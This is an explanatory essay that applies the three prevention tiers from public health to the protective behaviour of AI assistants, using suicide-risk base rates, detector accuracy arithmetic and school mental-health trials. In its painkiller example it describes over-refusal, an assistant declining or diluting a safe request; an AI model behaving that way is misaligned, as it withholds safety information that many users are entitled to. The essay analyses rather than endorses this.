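# Universal, selective and indicated prevention as a guide to safety behaviour in general-purpose AI assistants

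## What are the three tiers of prevention, and how could they apply to an assistant?

Prevention science is the study of how to stop health problems before they start. Its researchers sort protective measures into three tiers, according to who should receive them. Universal prevention goes to a whole population, whatever each person's risk. Selective prevention goes to a group whose average risk is raised, even if its members show no sign of trouble. Indicated prevention goes to an individual who shows a sign of risk but does not yet have the full problem. Robert Gordon proposed the tiers for physical disease in *An Operational Classification of Disease Prevention* (1983). Mrazek and Haggerty adapted them to mental health in *Reducing Risks for Mental Disorders* (1994), a US Institute of Medicine committee report. Researchers still use the 1994 version, and *Beyond Risk Prediction* (2026)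 uses it to lay out the options in suicide prevention. Researchers have also documented well-meant programmes that left people worse off.

Companies that run general-purpose assistants also have to decide who should get which protection. A general-purpose assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is an AI chatbot offered to the public for any task. The audience is very large and mixed. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). About 5% of messages to ChatGPT concern health, and tens of millions of people ask it health questions every day, according to OpenAI figures cited in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026). More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm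 with it, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026).

An assistant's protective behaviour is anything it does to keep a user from harm. Most of the forms in use appear in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and in a description of Claude's safeguards that Anthropic published in December 2025:

- refusing a request, as ChatGPT does when someone wants instructions for self-harm;
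- answering, but with a warning or some safety information;
- crisis referral, which means pointing a user to a helpline, emergency service or other human help (on Claude, a small model scans conversations for signs of suicidal thinking and sets off a banner with helplines);
- suggesting a break after long use;
- limiting features, or closing the account altogether, as Anthropic does with accounts that it confirms belong to minors;
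- alerting a person, such as a parent or an adult whom the user nominated beforehand.

Claude's banner may also offer a digital safety plan, which Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* describes as a short personal plan for getting through moments of suicidal thinking.

### Gordon's classification

Before 1983, textbooks sorted prevention by the stage of the disease. Primary prevention came before the disease began biologically, secondary prevention once doctors could recognise it but before it caused suffering, and tertiary prevention after that, to stop further decline.

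Gordon, a physician at the US National Institutes of Health, objected that this scheme depends on knowing when a disease begins. That is usually clear for an infection or an injury, but not for the chronic illnesses that had become the main causes of death. A heart attack could be said to begin with the first pain, or with damage to the artery walls that may date from youth. He also objected that the scheme treated similar conditions differently. High blood sugar, high blood pressure and high cholesterol can all occur in people who feel well, each predicts later illness, and doctors can lower each. Yet doctors called diabetes and hypertension diseases and high cholesterol a risk factor, so a diet for cholesterol counted as primary prevention while a drug for blood pressure counted as treatment.

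He also objected to the terms themselves, because "secondary" sounds second-rate and a lay official in charge of a prevention budget might take it that way. But careful analysis often shows that a measure does the most good when only a high-risk group receives it.

So he sorted measures by who should get them. Universal measures are for everyone, such as wearing a seat belt, eating adequately and looking after one's teeth, and most people can follow them without professional advice. Selective measures are for particular groups, such as safety goggles for machinists, rabies vaccination for vets and annual flu vaccination for the elderly. Indicated measures, such as control of high blood pressure, are only for people in whom an examination has found something wrong.

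As these examples illustrate, a measure should be used in the widest group for which its benefits outweigh its costs and risks. Goggles might, very rarely, save an office worker's eye, but the benefit is too small to justify wearing them at a desk.

Gordon wrote that indicated measures are "usually not totally benign or minimal in cost". If they were harmless and cheap, it would make sense to give them to people at lower risk too, and they would become selective or universal measures. A measure therefore usually stays in the indicated tier because it is expensive or inconvenient, or has side effects. Finding the people who need it has drawbacks too, so Gordon wanted planners to weigh a measure's cost, risks, availability and effectiveness before they began screening.

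A measure's tier can therefore change. A safer version of a drug might suit a wider group. If evidence shows that a universal measure has an overlooked harm, fewer people should receive it.

### The version for mental disorders

Mental disorders add a difficulty because it is often unclear whether someone has one. Mrazek and Haggerty point out that agreement on what counts as a case depends on the diagnostic system, the instrument and the assessor's theoretical views. People can also have symptoms and trouble coping without meeting the criteria for any diagnosis.

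Their committee kept the three tiers but widened the indicated one. Gordon had reserved indicated measures for people who felt well but had a detectable abnormality. The committee also included people with early symptoms that were not severe enough for a diagnosis. One of its examples is a training programme in parent-child interaction for children whose parents have noticed behaviour problems. The committee also set out how much cost and risk it would accept at each tier.

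| Tier | An example from 1994 | Acceptable cost | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | A programme to prevent distress and divorce, for couples planning marriage | Low per person | Low |
| Selective | Support groups for elderly widows | Up to moderate | Minimal or none |
| Indicated | Parent-child training for children with behaviour problems | May be high | Some |

A low cost per person can still add up to a large total. A course for every couple about to marry is cheap per couple but, as Mrazek and Haggerty note, very expensive overall.

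In the 1994 report, the tier depends on why people were chosen, not on the condition they turn out to have. A school-wide programme is universal even though some pupils will already have a disorder, because they weren't chosen for it. If the same pupils were chosen because of early symptoms, the programme would be indicated. The tier also depends on how the whole population is defined. Gordon counted avoiding alcohol in pregnancy as selective because pregnant women are a subgroup of everyone, while Mrazek and Haggerty list prenatal care as universal because it suits every member of the eligible group. Similarly, an assistant's rule for teenagers is selective in a product for all ages and universal in a product only for teenagers.

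In 1994, Mrazek and Haggerty complained that people were blending the two schemes and adding to the confusion. According to *The potential for genomics to help guide preventive strategies in psychiatry*, the World Health Organization adopted a hybrid in 2004 that made universal, selective and indicated prevention subdivisions of primary prevention.

A later criticism from within prevention science is that the tiers sort measures by whom they target and not by how they work. A casino can bar a high-risk gambler, a counsellor can teach him to resist the urge, and a doctor can give him brief advice. All of these are indicated measures, but barring him removes an opportunity, counselling builds a skill, and advice supplies information. An assistant's protective behaviours also work in different ways. A refusal withholds what the user asked for, a warning gives information, and an alert to a parent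 brings in another person. Knowing that a user belongs in the indicated tier is therefore not enough to decide which of these would help.

### Where prevention ends

All three tiers exclude people who already have the problem. Gordon used the word "preventive" only for measures aimed at people who feel no discomfort or disability from the condition at the time. His reasons were practical. People who are suffering tend to seek help, whereas people who feel well need persuading. Prevention also involves estimating the odds of an illness, which is unnecessary once the illness is present.

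By this definition, helping a person already in crisis is not prevention, even though in everyday speech talking someone through a suicidal night prevents a death. The person needs treatment, or someone to keep them safe until treatment is possible. His point about motivation seems to fit a broken arm better than a suicidal crisis, in which a person may not look for help at all. The distinction between prevention and treatment still holds without that point, because what a person in crisis needs no longer depends on a prediction of risk.

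For Mrazek and Haggerty, the boundary between indicated prevention and treatment matters ethically. Treatment relieves a condition the patient already has. Indicated prevention rests on probabilities. The disorder might never have developed, and any benefit may be months or years away. Anyone who asks people to accept an indicated measure should explain this to them. The committee also worried that professionals who dislike diagnosing children might misuse the label by describing a child who needs treatment as a candidate for indicated prevention.

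In clinical practice, treatment and prevention can overlap. Lithium is a treatment for bipolar disorder, but it also serves as prevention if it eases a patient's depression enough to avert later alcohol dependence.

### One question from three users

Suppose that someone asks an assistant what dose of a common painkiller is safe.

If the assistant knows nothing about the user beyond the question, anything it adds to the answer goes to everyone who asks, so the measure is universal. It might give the dose on the label and a reminder to check whether any other medicine the user takes contains the same ingredient. This adds only a line to read and is useful to almost anyone who has the medicine. Refusing to answer would also be a universal measure, but a bad one by Gordon's criterion, because it would deprive a great many people of safety information on account of a few. This is usually called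 over-refusal, which means declining a request that was safe to answer, or giving a diluted answer to it. A helpline number under every such answer is harder to judge. It is a small burden on each reader, but it would go to huge numbers of people who only have a headache, and whether it is worth including depends partly on how rare danger is among those who ask.

Now suppose the company believes the account belongs to a 15-year-old, but nothing suggests that this teenager is in trouble. Any extra care would be selective prevention, because it is based on the user's age group. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), for example, calls for extra care with users aged 13 to 17 on topics that include self-harm and dangerous substances, and for encouraging them to turn to people they trust offline. On the painkiller question, the assistant could give guidance suited to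 the user's age and suggest talking to a parent or pharmacist.

Gordon's selective tier fits assistants imperfectly, because he had in mind groups that anyone can recognise, such as machinists or the elderly, and an assistant cannot see its user. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, ChatGPT estimates age from signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day when someone is active and the user's stated age. When OpenAI is unsure, it applies the teenage version by default, so some adults will get it too. They can then verify their age to have the protections lifted, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Anthropic also regards younger users as at heightened risk, but it requires users of Claude to be 18 or over.

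In the last version, the user writes about feeling hopeless and, a few messages later, asks about the painkiller. This is a sign from one individual, so any response to it is indicated prevention, but only in the 1994 sense. Hopelessness is already a form of suffering, and Gordon might well have said that this person was past prevention. The assistant could ask how the user is doing before it says anything about doses, and mention people who could help. Unlike the label reminder, this has drawbacks. The remark may have been about something minor, such as a football team, and the user may find the question intrusive or stop confiding in the assistant. By Gordon's corollary, the assistant should use a measure with such drawbacks only when it sees a sign, not with everyone who has a headache.

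If the user then writes about being in immediate danger, the assistant should stop estimating risk and get them to human help quickly.

Some real features span more than one tier. OpenAI offers Trusted Contact to every adult user, who may nominate another adult for ChatGPT to notify. The notification goes out only if automated systems detect a serious concern about self-harm and trained reviewers agree, and it contains no transcript. The offer is universal, but the alert depends on signs from one person, who may already be in crisis. NPR observed that setting up the feature may be hard for someone in crisis, so it will mostly protect people who set it up while they were well. Alerts to parents work similarly, except that the offer is selective, because it covers only teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's.

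Applying the tiers to an assistant is an analogy. Gordon was writing about vaccines and goggles, and the committee about programmes such as home visits and preschools. An assistant does not carry out clinical examinations or work towards a diagnosis. It often has one message to go on and a few seconds to respond, and the user did not sign up for a prevention programme. OpenAI describes its approach to teenagers in terms of prevention and early intervention, but this shared vocabulary is not evidence that the tiers work for chatbots. The easiest part to carry over is Gordon's habit of asking, for each measure, how wide a group it benefits.

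### Delivering prevention through conversational AI

Kabrel, Stade and colleagues (2026) apply the tiers to AI directly, but for a different purpose. In *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care*, they argue that developers have focused too much on chatbots that imitate therapists. They see more near-term value in parts of the care system where patients currently get little or no support, such as prevention.

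Kabrel and colleagues suggest that conversational AI could deliver prevention programmes at every tier. For universal prevention, public health apps, workplaces and schools could offer optional tools that teach people about mental health, help them manage stress or track their mood. Selective and indicated programmes would reach people through health records or a referral from a school counsellor or general practitioner. The evidence for this is modest and mostly indirect. Kabrel and colleagues cite findings that digital prevention programmes on websites and apps have a small but significant effect, and that more engaging programmes work better. They therefore argue that conversational AI deserves investigation because it may hold people's attention longer, and they call for controlled trials against existing programmes.

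In this proposal the conversation is itself the preventive measure, and users seek it out or are sent by a professional, whereas people come to a general-purpose assistant for something else and any protection is incidental. Kabrel and colleagues want a qualified clinician or care coordinator to remain answerable for each patient, so that the AI may flag a concern but never makes a clinically consequential decision alone. They note that general-purpose chatbots have no clinician overseeing them, follow no validated clinical protocol and are not part of any care pathway. They would also require any conversational AI used in care to recognise acute risk, give crisis resources and escalate to a human contact, and general-purpose assistants already do versions of this.

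Kabrel and colleagues expect universal tools to escape medical-device rules in most countries, because these tools make no clinical determinations. They write that selective prevention may involve identifying people who are at risk or "subclinical", which regulators could treat as clinical assessment. But by their own definitions, people with symptoms below the threshold for a diagnosis belong to indicated prevention, so the paper blurs the tiers it sets out to use. They also worry that approved tools could normalise taking mental health problems to any chatbot, though they note that growing numbers of people are doing so anyway.

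## When is protection worth giving to everyone, and when only to some?

A short inequality captures Gordon's advice to use each measure in the widest group for which it does more good than harm. Suppose that a user has a chance *p* of being at risk of suicide. A protective measure does an average amount of good, *b*, to someone at risk, and an average amount of harm, *h*, to someone who is not. If an assistant uses the measure with this user, the expected good is *p* × *b* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *h*. The measure pays when the good is larger, which means when

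*p*/(1 − *p*) > *h*/*b*

Whether a protective measure is worth giving to everyone depends partly on the odds that a user is at risk. If one user in five is at risk, the odds are 1 to 4, and the measure is worth giving to everyone as long as the harm it does to a person who doesn't need it is less than a quarter of the good it does to a person who does.

The value of *p* in the formula depends on the type of measure. For a universal measure, *p* is the share of all users who are at risk. For a selective measure, it is the share of the targeted group who are at risk, and for an indicated measure, it is the chance that someone who shows the warning sign is in danger. The more harm a measure does to people who don't need it, the higher *p* must be to justify it.

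Estimating *b* and *h* is harder. Most people at risk will probably scroll past a helpline number, so its average benefit is far less than the value of a life saved. *h* ranges from a second's irritation to a useful answer withheld or a user who stops confiding in the assistant.

### How rare is danger?

The usual estimate of *p* for ChatGPT comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts this at 1.2 million people, based on about 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people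 fall into more than one of these categories.

There seems to be no figure newer than the October 2025 data, which NPR was still using in September 2026. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) says only that dangerous conversations are rare.

If *p*, the share of people at risk, is 0.15%, there are about 666 people not at risk for each person who is. A measure given to everyone is therefore worthwhile only if *h*, the average harm to a person not at risk, is less than about 1/666 of *b*, the average benefit to a person at risk. For example, a helpline number under every answer about painkillers might cause each reader with a headache one second of mild irritation. It is worthwhile if the average benefit to a suicidal reader outweighs about eleven minutes of such irritation, which seems likely. A refusal that sends each reader with a headache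 on a ten-minute search would have to do a suicidal reader enough good to outweigh 111 hours of other people's searching, which is doubtful when the safe dose is printed on the packet.

The limit also depends on how often users encounter the measure. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. If a measure is attached to every message, the odds that a given message contains such signs are about 1 to 2,000, so *h* can be only about a third as large as for a measure that each user encounters once a week.

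These percentages measure conversations that OpenAI detected, not people at risk. A suicidal person may use ChatGPT only for recipes that week, and a detector may mistake a novelist's research for a plan. OpenAI calls detection an ongoing area of research and warns that, because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly. If the true share were 1.5%, a universal measure would be worthwhile as long as *h* was less than about 1/66 of *b*.

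OpenAI has published a little evidence on *h* for one measure, the "safety summaries" that ChatGPT can draw on. These are short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. Internal tests showed no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with the notes and those written without them, so the harm is probably small for most users. But a preference test on everyday chats would not detect harm to someone whom a note wrongly describes as dangerous. Such errors are possible, since the notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

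### What a detector changes

A company can raise *p* by using the measure only with users whom a detector has flagged. The detector's sensitivity is the share of at-risk users it flags, and its specificity is the share of other users it does not flag. Together with the base rate, which is the share of all users who are at risk, these determine the positive predictive value, the share of flagged users who are at risk.

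If 1,500 of a million users are at risk, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 1,350 of them, along with 9,985 (1%) of the other users. Only about 12% of the people flagged would be at risk (the positive predictive value), even though the detector is right about 99% of users. OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

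Still, 12% is about eighty times the base rate. Among flagged users the odds are about 1 to 7, so the measure does more good than harm if *h* is less than about 1/7 of *b*. A quick way to get these odds is to multiply the original odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the share of people not at risk who are flagged. Here it is 90% divided by 1%, or 90.

Algorithms for predicting suicide have a sensitivity of roughly 45% and a specificity of roughly 95%, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 9.

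| Per million users, 1,500 of them at risk | 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 45% sensitivity, 95% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| At risk and flagged | 1,350 | 675 |
| At risk and missed | 150 | 825 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,985 | 49,925 |
| Positive predictive value | About 12% | About 1.3% |
| Using the measure with flagged users pays if *h* is below | 1/7 of *b* | 1/74 of *b* |
| Extending it to everyone else also pays if *h* is below | 1/6,590 of *b* | 1/1,150 of *b* |

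The last row comes from applying the rule to users the detector did not flag. With the better detector, only 150 of them are at risk, against 988,515 who are not. So a measure can pass the 1/666 test and still do more good if given only to flagged users. If *h* is 1/1,000 of *b*, giving the measure to all million users yields a net gain of about 500 times *b*, while giving it only to flagged users yields about 1,340 times *b*. If a good detector is available, a measure has to be almost harmless to be worth giving to everyone. A worse detector strengthens the case for universal measures because it misses more of the people at risk.

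This arithmetic leaves out the harms of detection, including the loss of privacy when a system scans everyone's conversations. It may also underestimate how accurate detectors are. If OpenAI's 0.15% is simply the share of users flagged, its method wrongly flagged at most 0.15% of all users, which implies a specificity above 99.8%. With 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, false alarms would drop to about 1,000 per million and the positive predictive value would rise to 57%. When danger is this rare, a small gain in specificity raises the positive predictive value more than a large gain in sensitivity.

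### Rose's case for the whole population

The worse detector in the table misses more than half of the people at risk. In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that this happens often in medicine, because many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. In his figures, the risk was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and almost 35 per 1,000 for mothers over 45. But mothers under 30 had 78% of all births, and therefore about half of the babies with Down's syndrome, while mothers of 40 and over had only 13% of the babies with the condition.

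Heart disease followed a similar pattern in a British prevention project. The 2% of men with both risk factors and early signs of heart disease had by far the highest risk. Yet 78% of them had no heart attack in the next five years, and 88% of the heart attacks happened to other men.

Rose contrasted a high-risk strategy, which finds susceptible people and protects them, with a population strategy, which lowers the risk for everybody. He calculated that lowering the whole population's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would cut deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%. The population strategy can also address causes that comparisons between individuals cannot detect. Rose wrote that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, researchers would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only inherited susceptibility would distinguish the patients from everyone else. Similarly,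 if an assistant flattered all its users, comparing them might show who was most susceptible but miss the overall harm.

Rose acknowledged the drawbacks of protecting everyone. His "prevention paradox" is that a measure can do a population a lot of good but offer little to each person who takes part. Most people who wear a seat belt on a given day would have got home safely without it. This makes people hard to motivate. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (2026) describes a resulting tendency to favour the high-risk strategy, which attracts money and political attention because it concentrates on those who seem most likely to benefit.

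When each person benefits only a little, a small harm can also easily outweigh the benefit. Rose's example was clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that the World Health Organization tested in a large trial. Its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 each year, but it seems to have killed more people than it saved. He concluded that removing an unnatural exposure, such as smoke, can be presumed fairly safe, but adding a protective measure requires good evidence of safety. By this reasoning, adding a warning for every user of an assistant would need stronger evidence than removing a harmful feature. *Combating Disease Mongering* criticises the medical world for accepting Rose's argument for treating whole populations but forgetting his warnings about the side effects.

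*A conceptual framework for selecting appropriate populations for public health interventions* recounts a different objection to Rose. Katherine Frohlich and Louise Potvin argued that population measures can widen inequalities, because risk factors are unevenly spread and people differ in how well they can make use of help. If better-off people benefit more from a measure, the gap grows even as the average improves, and underlying causes such as poverty remain. To complement population measures, Frohlich and Potvin proposed extra measures for "vulnerable populations", groups whose shared social characteristics expose them to many risks at once.

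Trusted Contact, the ChatGPT feature that lets adults nominate someone for OpenAI to alert, may not reach the people who need it most. Neither NPR's reporter nor her editor had received a notice about it, and the app did not mention it when a colleague opened a new account. The suicide researcher Holly Wilcox told NPR it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. But even a universal offer might mostly reach people who already have someone to turn to. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman expects people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be more reluctant to sign up, because people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. Her view is expert opinion, and nobody outside OpenAI can check who uses the feature, because the company reported "good adoption" but gave NPR no numbers.

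### How well can anyone predict suicide?

How far Rose's argument applies to suicide depends on how well anyone can identify the people in danger, and clinicians have tried for decades with poor results. *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide* (2018) tested four scales on people who had come to hospital after harming themselves. On every scale, fewer than 1% of the patients rated at higher risk died by suicide within six months. One scale flagged 89% of the people who died and 89% of those who didn't, so it did not distinguish between the two groups. Another rated 15 of the 18 people who died as low risk. According to the University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used*, a 2017 study found that most such scales did no better than the clinician's or the patient's own estimate.

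Machine learning has not solved the problem of predicting suicide and self-harm. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In the cohort studies, which follow a population over time, the algorithms had a sensitivity of about 45%, meaning they classed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide as low risk. Their specificity was 93% to 95%. The positive predictive value was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm that led to hospital treatment. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias.

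Some studies report much better results because of how they choose their samples. In a case-control study, researchers select people with and without the outcome, often in equal numbers, so the outcome is no longer rare in the sample. In one such study of children in US emergency departments, 47% of the sample had harmed themselves, and the algorithm had a positive predictive value of 90%. If it were used where 2.1% of patients harm themselves, the average Spittal and colleagues found in cohort studies, its positive predictive value would be about 18%.

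The base rate matters just as much when the algorithm stays the same. Spittal and colleagues calculated positive predictive values for a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly above what they found in practice. The value would be 0.1% for suicide within a year in the general population, 17% for suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm, and 66% for repeated self-harm in the same patients.

The same arithmetic applies to a newer type of model. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* (2025) used a transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots. The 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk included 34% to 45% of those who died by suicide, depending on the period. But only 0.2% of that group died by suicide within a week, and 1.6% within six months.

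All of these tools predict a future event, mostly from medical records. An assistant's detector looks for something in the current conversation, and recognising that a person has just written about wanting to die is easier than predicting a future death. The 45% and 95% in the table are therefore pessimistic estimates for an assistant's detector, but they are suitable for a company that wants to predict which of its users will later attempt suicide.

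In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises against using risk scales, or categories such as low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment. NHS England's 2025 guidance for mental health practitioners, *Staying safe from suicide*, calls the continued use of fixed risk categories "unacceptable", because suicidal impulses can change within minutes. It says practitioners should instead work out with each person what makes them more or less safe, and write a safety plan together. In the United States, according to Spittal and colleagues, the US Preventive Services Task Force does not advise primary care doctors to screen their patients for suicide risk, but the Joint Commission recommends asking every patient over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal thoughts.

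NHS England reports that of every five people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services, clinicians had rated four as being at low or no risk when they last saw them. On its own, this is weak evidence that the ratings fail, because we also need to know what share of all patients get such a rating. If it were 95%, the remaining 5% of patients would account for a fifth of the deaths, and the ratings would have some predictive value. Most of the deaths would still come from the large group at lower risk, as in Rose's pattern. The statistic is a good reason not to deny people help because of a low rating.

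Some researchers think the guidance is too strict. Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, argue that NICE drew strong conclusions from a review of very little evidence. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (2024) points out that a low positive predictive value can be good enough if the intervention is cheap. It cites an economic study of safety planning and follow-up phone calls in US primary care. At 95% specificity, this package was worth its cost if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide, or 0.07% would die by it. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the thresholds were 1.7% and 0.2%.

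This is the same rule as before, with money counted among the harms. A threshold of 0.8% means that correctly flagging one patient who would attempt suicide can justify giving the package to about 124 others who would not. Even the 0.1% that Spittal and colleagues calculated for the general population is just above the threshold for deaths, but the costs would be different outside US primary care.

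Spittal and colleagues are not persuaded by the same economic study. A cut-off high enough to flag only a few patients misses most of the people who will harm themselves, including some who would have benefited from help. They would rather offer every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm a needs assessment and proven aftercare, without sorting them by risk first. These patients are already a high-risk group, so the proposal is closer to a selective measure than a universal one, and it gives little support to treating all users of a chatbot as though they might be suicidal. Much of the disagreement is about what a flag is for, and using one to add a simple offer of help is easier to defend than using its absence to turn someone away.

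### Harm to people at risk, and risk to other people

The rule assumes that the measure helps people at risk, at least on average, but some measures may hurt some of them. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, reports accounts from people who have been suicidal and others that sending the police or an ambulance can go badly, especially for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. They also said that some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will. NHS England likewise warns that fear of hospital often stops people from disclosing suicidal feelings. Saltz and Leibowicz add that an assistant that cuts off the conversation may in effect abandon someone in a crisis. None of this shows how often such harm occurs.

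In the formula, *b* has to be an average that includes these people. Suppose calling an ambulance helps nine in ten suicidal users and harms the tenth five times as much as it helps each of the others. If the benefit to each person helped is 1, *b* is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4.

If the odds were slightly worse, *b* would be negative and no value of *p* could justify the measure. A better detector would then do more harm, because it would more reliably apply the measure to the people at risk. Because *b* is an average, it can be positive even if the measure hurts some people.

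The rule also works best when the same person stands to gain and to lose. Any user might one day be suicidal, so a user could reasonably accept an unneeded helpline number in return for the chance that it will help later. With violence and abuse, the benefit goes to someone else. If an assistant refuses a request or alerts someone because a user may be planning to hurt a partner, this may protect the partner, but a wrongly suspected user is harmed and gets nothing in return. Adding up the benefits and harms doesn't settle how much an innocent user should have to bear for a stranger's safety.

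NHS England tells practitioners that risks such as harm to others need different principles and processes from suicide risk. OpenAI's safety summaries cover both self-harm and harm to others, but its October 2025 figures included no estimate of how many users might be a danger to others, so even *p* is missing for violence.

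## Can a programme for everyone harm some of the people it reaches?

It can, although the harm researchers have measured is mostly small, and they disagree about how much of it is real. Most of the evidence comes from schools, where whole classes get the same mental health lessons. Researchers usually assign entire schools at random to new lessons or their usual teaching, then compare pupils' questionnaire answers. Some of these trials point to iatrogenic harm, which is harm caused by the help itself, and some point to subgroup harm, a worse outcome in one part of the population that may not show in the average.

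Most effect sizes below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. An effect of 0.1 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 54th.

### Mindfulness lessons in UK schools

The largest trial of mindfulness lessons in schools is MYRIAD (My Resilience in Adolescence), which Kuyken, Ball and colleagues (2022) reported in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training*. It involved 84 UK schools and 8,376 pupils with an average age of 12. Teachers in 43 schools gave ten lessons on noticing thoughts, feelings and sensations, with short exercises. The other 41 schools kept their usual social and emotional teaching.

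A year later, the lessons had made no difference to any of the three main outcomes. The effect was 0.005 standard deviations on risk of depression, and 0.02 on both wellbeing and social, emotional and behavioural difficulties. The confidence intervals ruled out effects larger than about 0.07. Pupils went to nine of the ten lessons on average, so poor attendance wasn't the reason. But they hardly ever practised at home, and they rated the lessons 4.7 out of 10.

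The mindfulness group did slightly worse on five of 28 secondary outcomes and clearly better on none. These pupils reported more hyperactivity and inattention at both follow-ups. Just after the lessons, they reported more symptoms of panic and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and weaker mindfulness skills. After a year, their teachers reported more emotional symptoms in them.

In *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence* (2022), Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues used a statistical model to see which pupils did worse, sorting them into low-risk and high-risk groups based on their mental health at the start, their background and their school. After a year, high-risk pupils who had taken the mindfulness lessons scored 1.47 points higher on the depression questionnaire than high-risk pupils in the other schools (confidence interval 0.37 to 2.57), a difference of about 0.12 standard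 deviations. They also scored 0.88 points lower on wellbeing. Montero-Marin and colleagues considered these differences too small to matter clinically, but still concluded that the lessons may be unsuitable for pupils with existing or emerging symptoms.

An average can hide such a result. Suppose a third of pupils get 1.47 points worse and the other two thirds get about 0.6 points better. The average then changes by only 0.1, which is what Kuyken and colleagues found for the whole sample.

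If the MYRIAD subgroup result is right, *b*, the average benefit to people at risk, was negative for these lessons.

### Lessons from a therapy for severe distress

The WISE Teens trial in Australia produced larger negative effects, but its design was weaker. Harvey and colleagues (2023) adapted dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment first developed for people who repeatedly harmed themselves, into eight weekly lessons on handling emotions and relationships. According to The Mental Elf's *Universal DBT intervention in schools*, 1,071 pupils in four schools, with an average age of 13, took either these lessons or their usual health and physical education class.

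After the course, the WISE Teens group had more depression (by 0.22 standard deviations) and more anxiety (by 0.28) than the group that took the usual class. They also had more trouble regulating their emotions, a slightly lower quality of life, and worse relationships with both parents. The difference in relationships with fathers remained six months later.

The researchers had planned a randomised trial, but school timetables made that impossible, so the schools allocated classes by year group. One trial group was significantly older than the other. The researchers adjusted for age, but year groups can also differ in exams, friendships or teachers. Nearly all the pupils came from well-off areas, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

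About 30% of the WISE Teens group practised the skills regularly at home, and these pupils had less depression and anxiety than the rest. The skills may work when people use them, but it is equally possible that pupils who were already coping well found it easier to practise.

### The English trials

England's Department for Education paid for two much larger trials, which ran between 2018 and 2024. *Effectiveness of school mental health awareness interventions* (Deighton, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, AWARE, which covered 12,166 pupils in 153 secondary schools. Their *Effectiveness of school mental health and wellbeing promotion* (2025) reports the second, INSPIRE, which covered 20,489 pupils in 213 primary and secondary schools. In both trials, researchers randomly assigned schools to one of the programmes or to usual practice. The effect sizes in the table come from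 the National Elf Service's *AWARE and INSPIRE*.

| Programme | Format | Average result compared with usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Youth Aware of Mental Health (AWARE, ages 13–14) | Five lessons with role play, led by outside instructors | No clear effect on emotional difficulties at first; 0.08 more difficulties later |
| The Guide (AWARE, ages 13–14) | Six lessons on mental disorders, stigma and sources of help, from trained teachers | Intention to seek help up 0.10 at first; later, 0.09 more emotional difficulties and 0.08 lower life satisfaction |
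| Mindfulness exercises (INSPIRE, ages 8–13) | Five minutes every school day | No clear effect on emotional difficulties |
| Relaxation (INSPIRE, ages 8–13) | Five minutes every school day | No clear effect on emotional difficulties; intention to seek help up 0.12 later in secondary schools |
| Strategies for Safety and Wellbeing (INSPIRE, ages 8–13) | Eight lessons | Intention to seek help up 0.09 in primary schools; no clear effect in secondary schools |

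"At first" means three to six months after the programme started, and "later" nine to twelve months after it ended. The Guide did much of what its designers wanted, improving pupils' knowledge of mental health (0.26) and their attitudes to it (0.11). It would have looked like a success in a short trial that measured only knowledge and help-seeking. Because of the later results, Deighton and colleagues advise English secondary schools not to use either AWARE programme until researchers know more about the risk.

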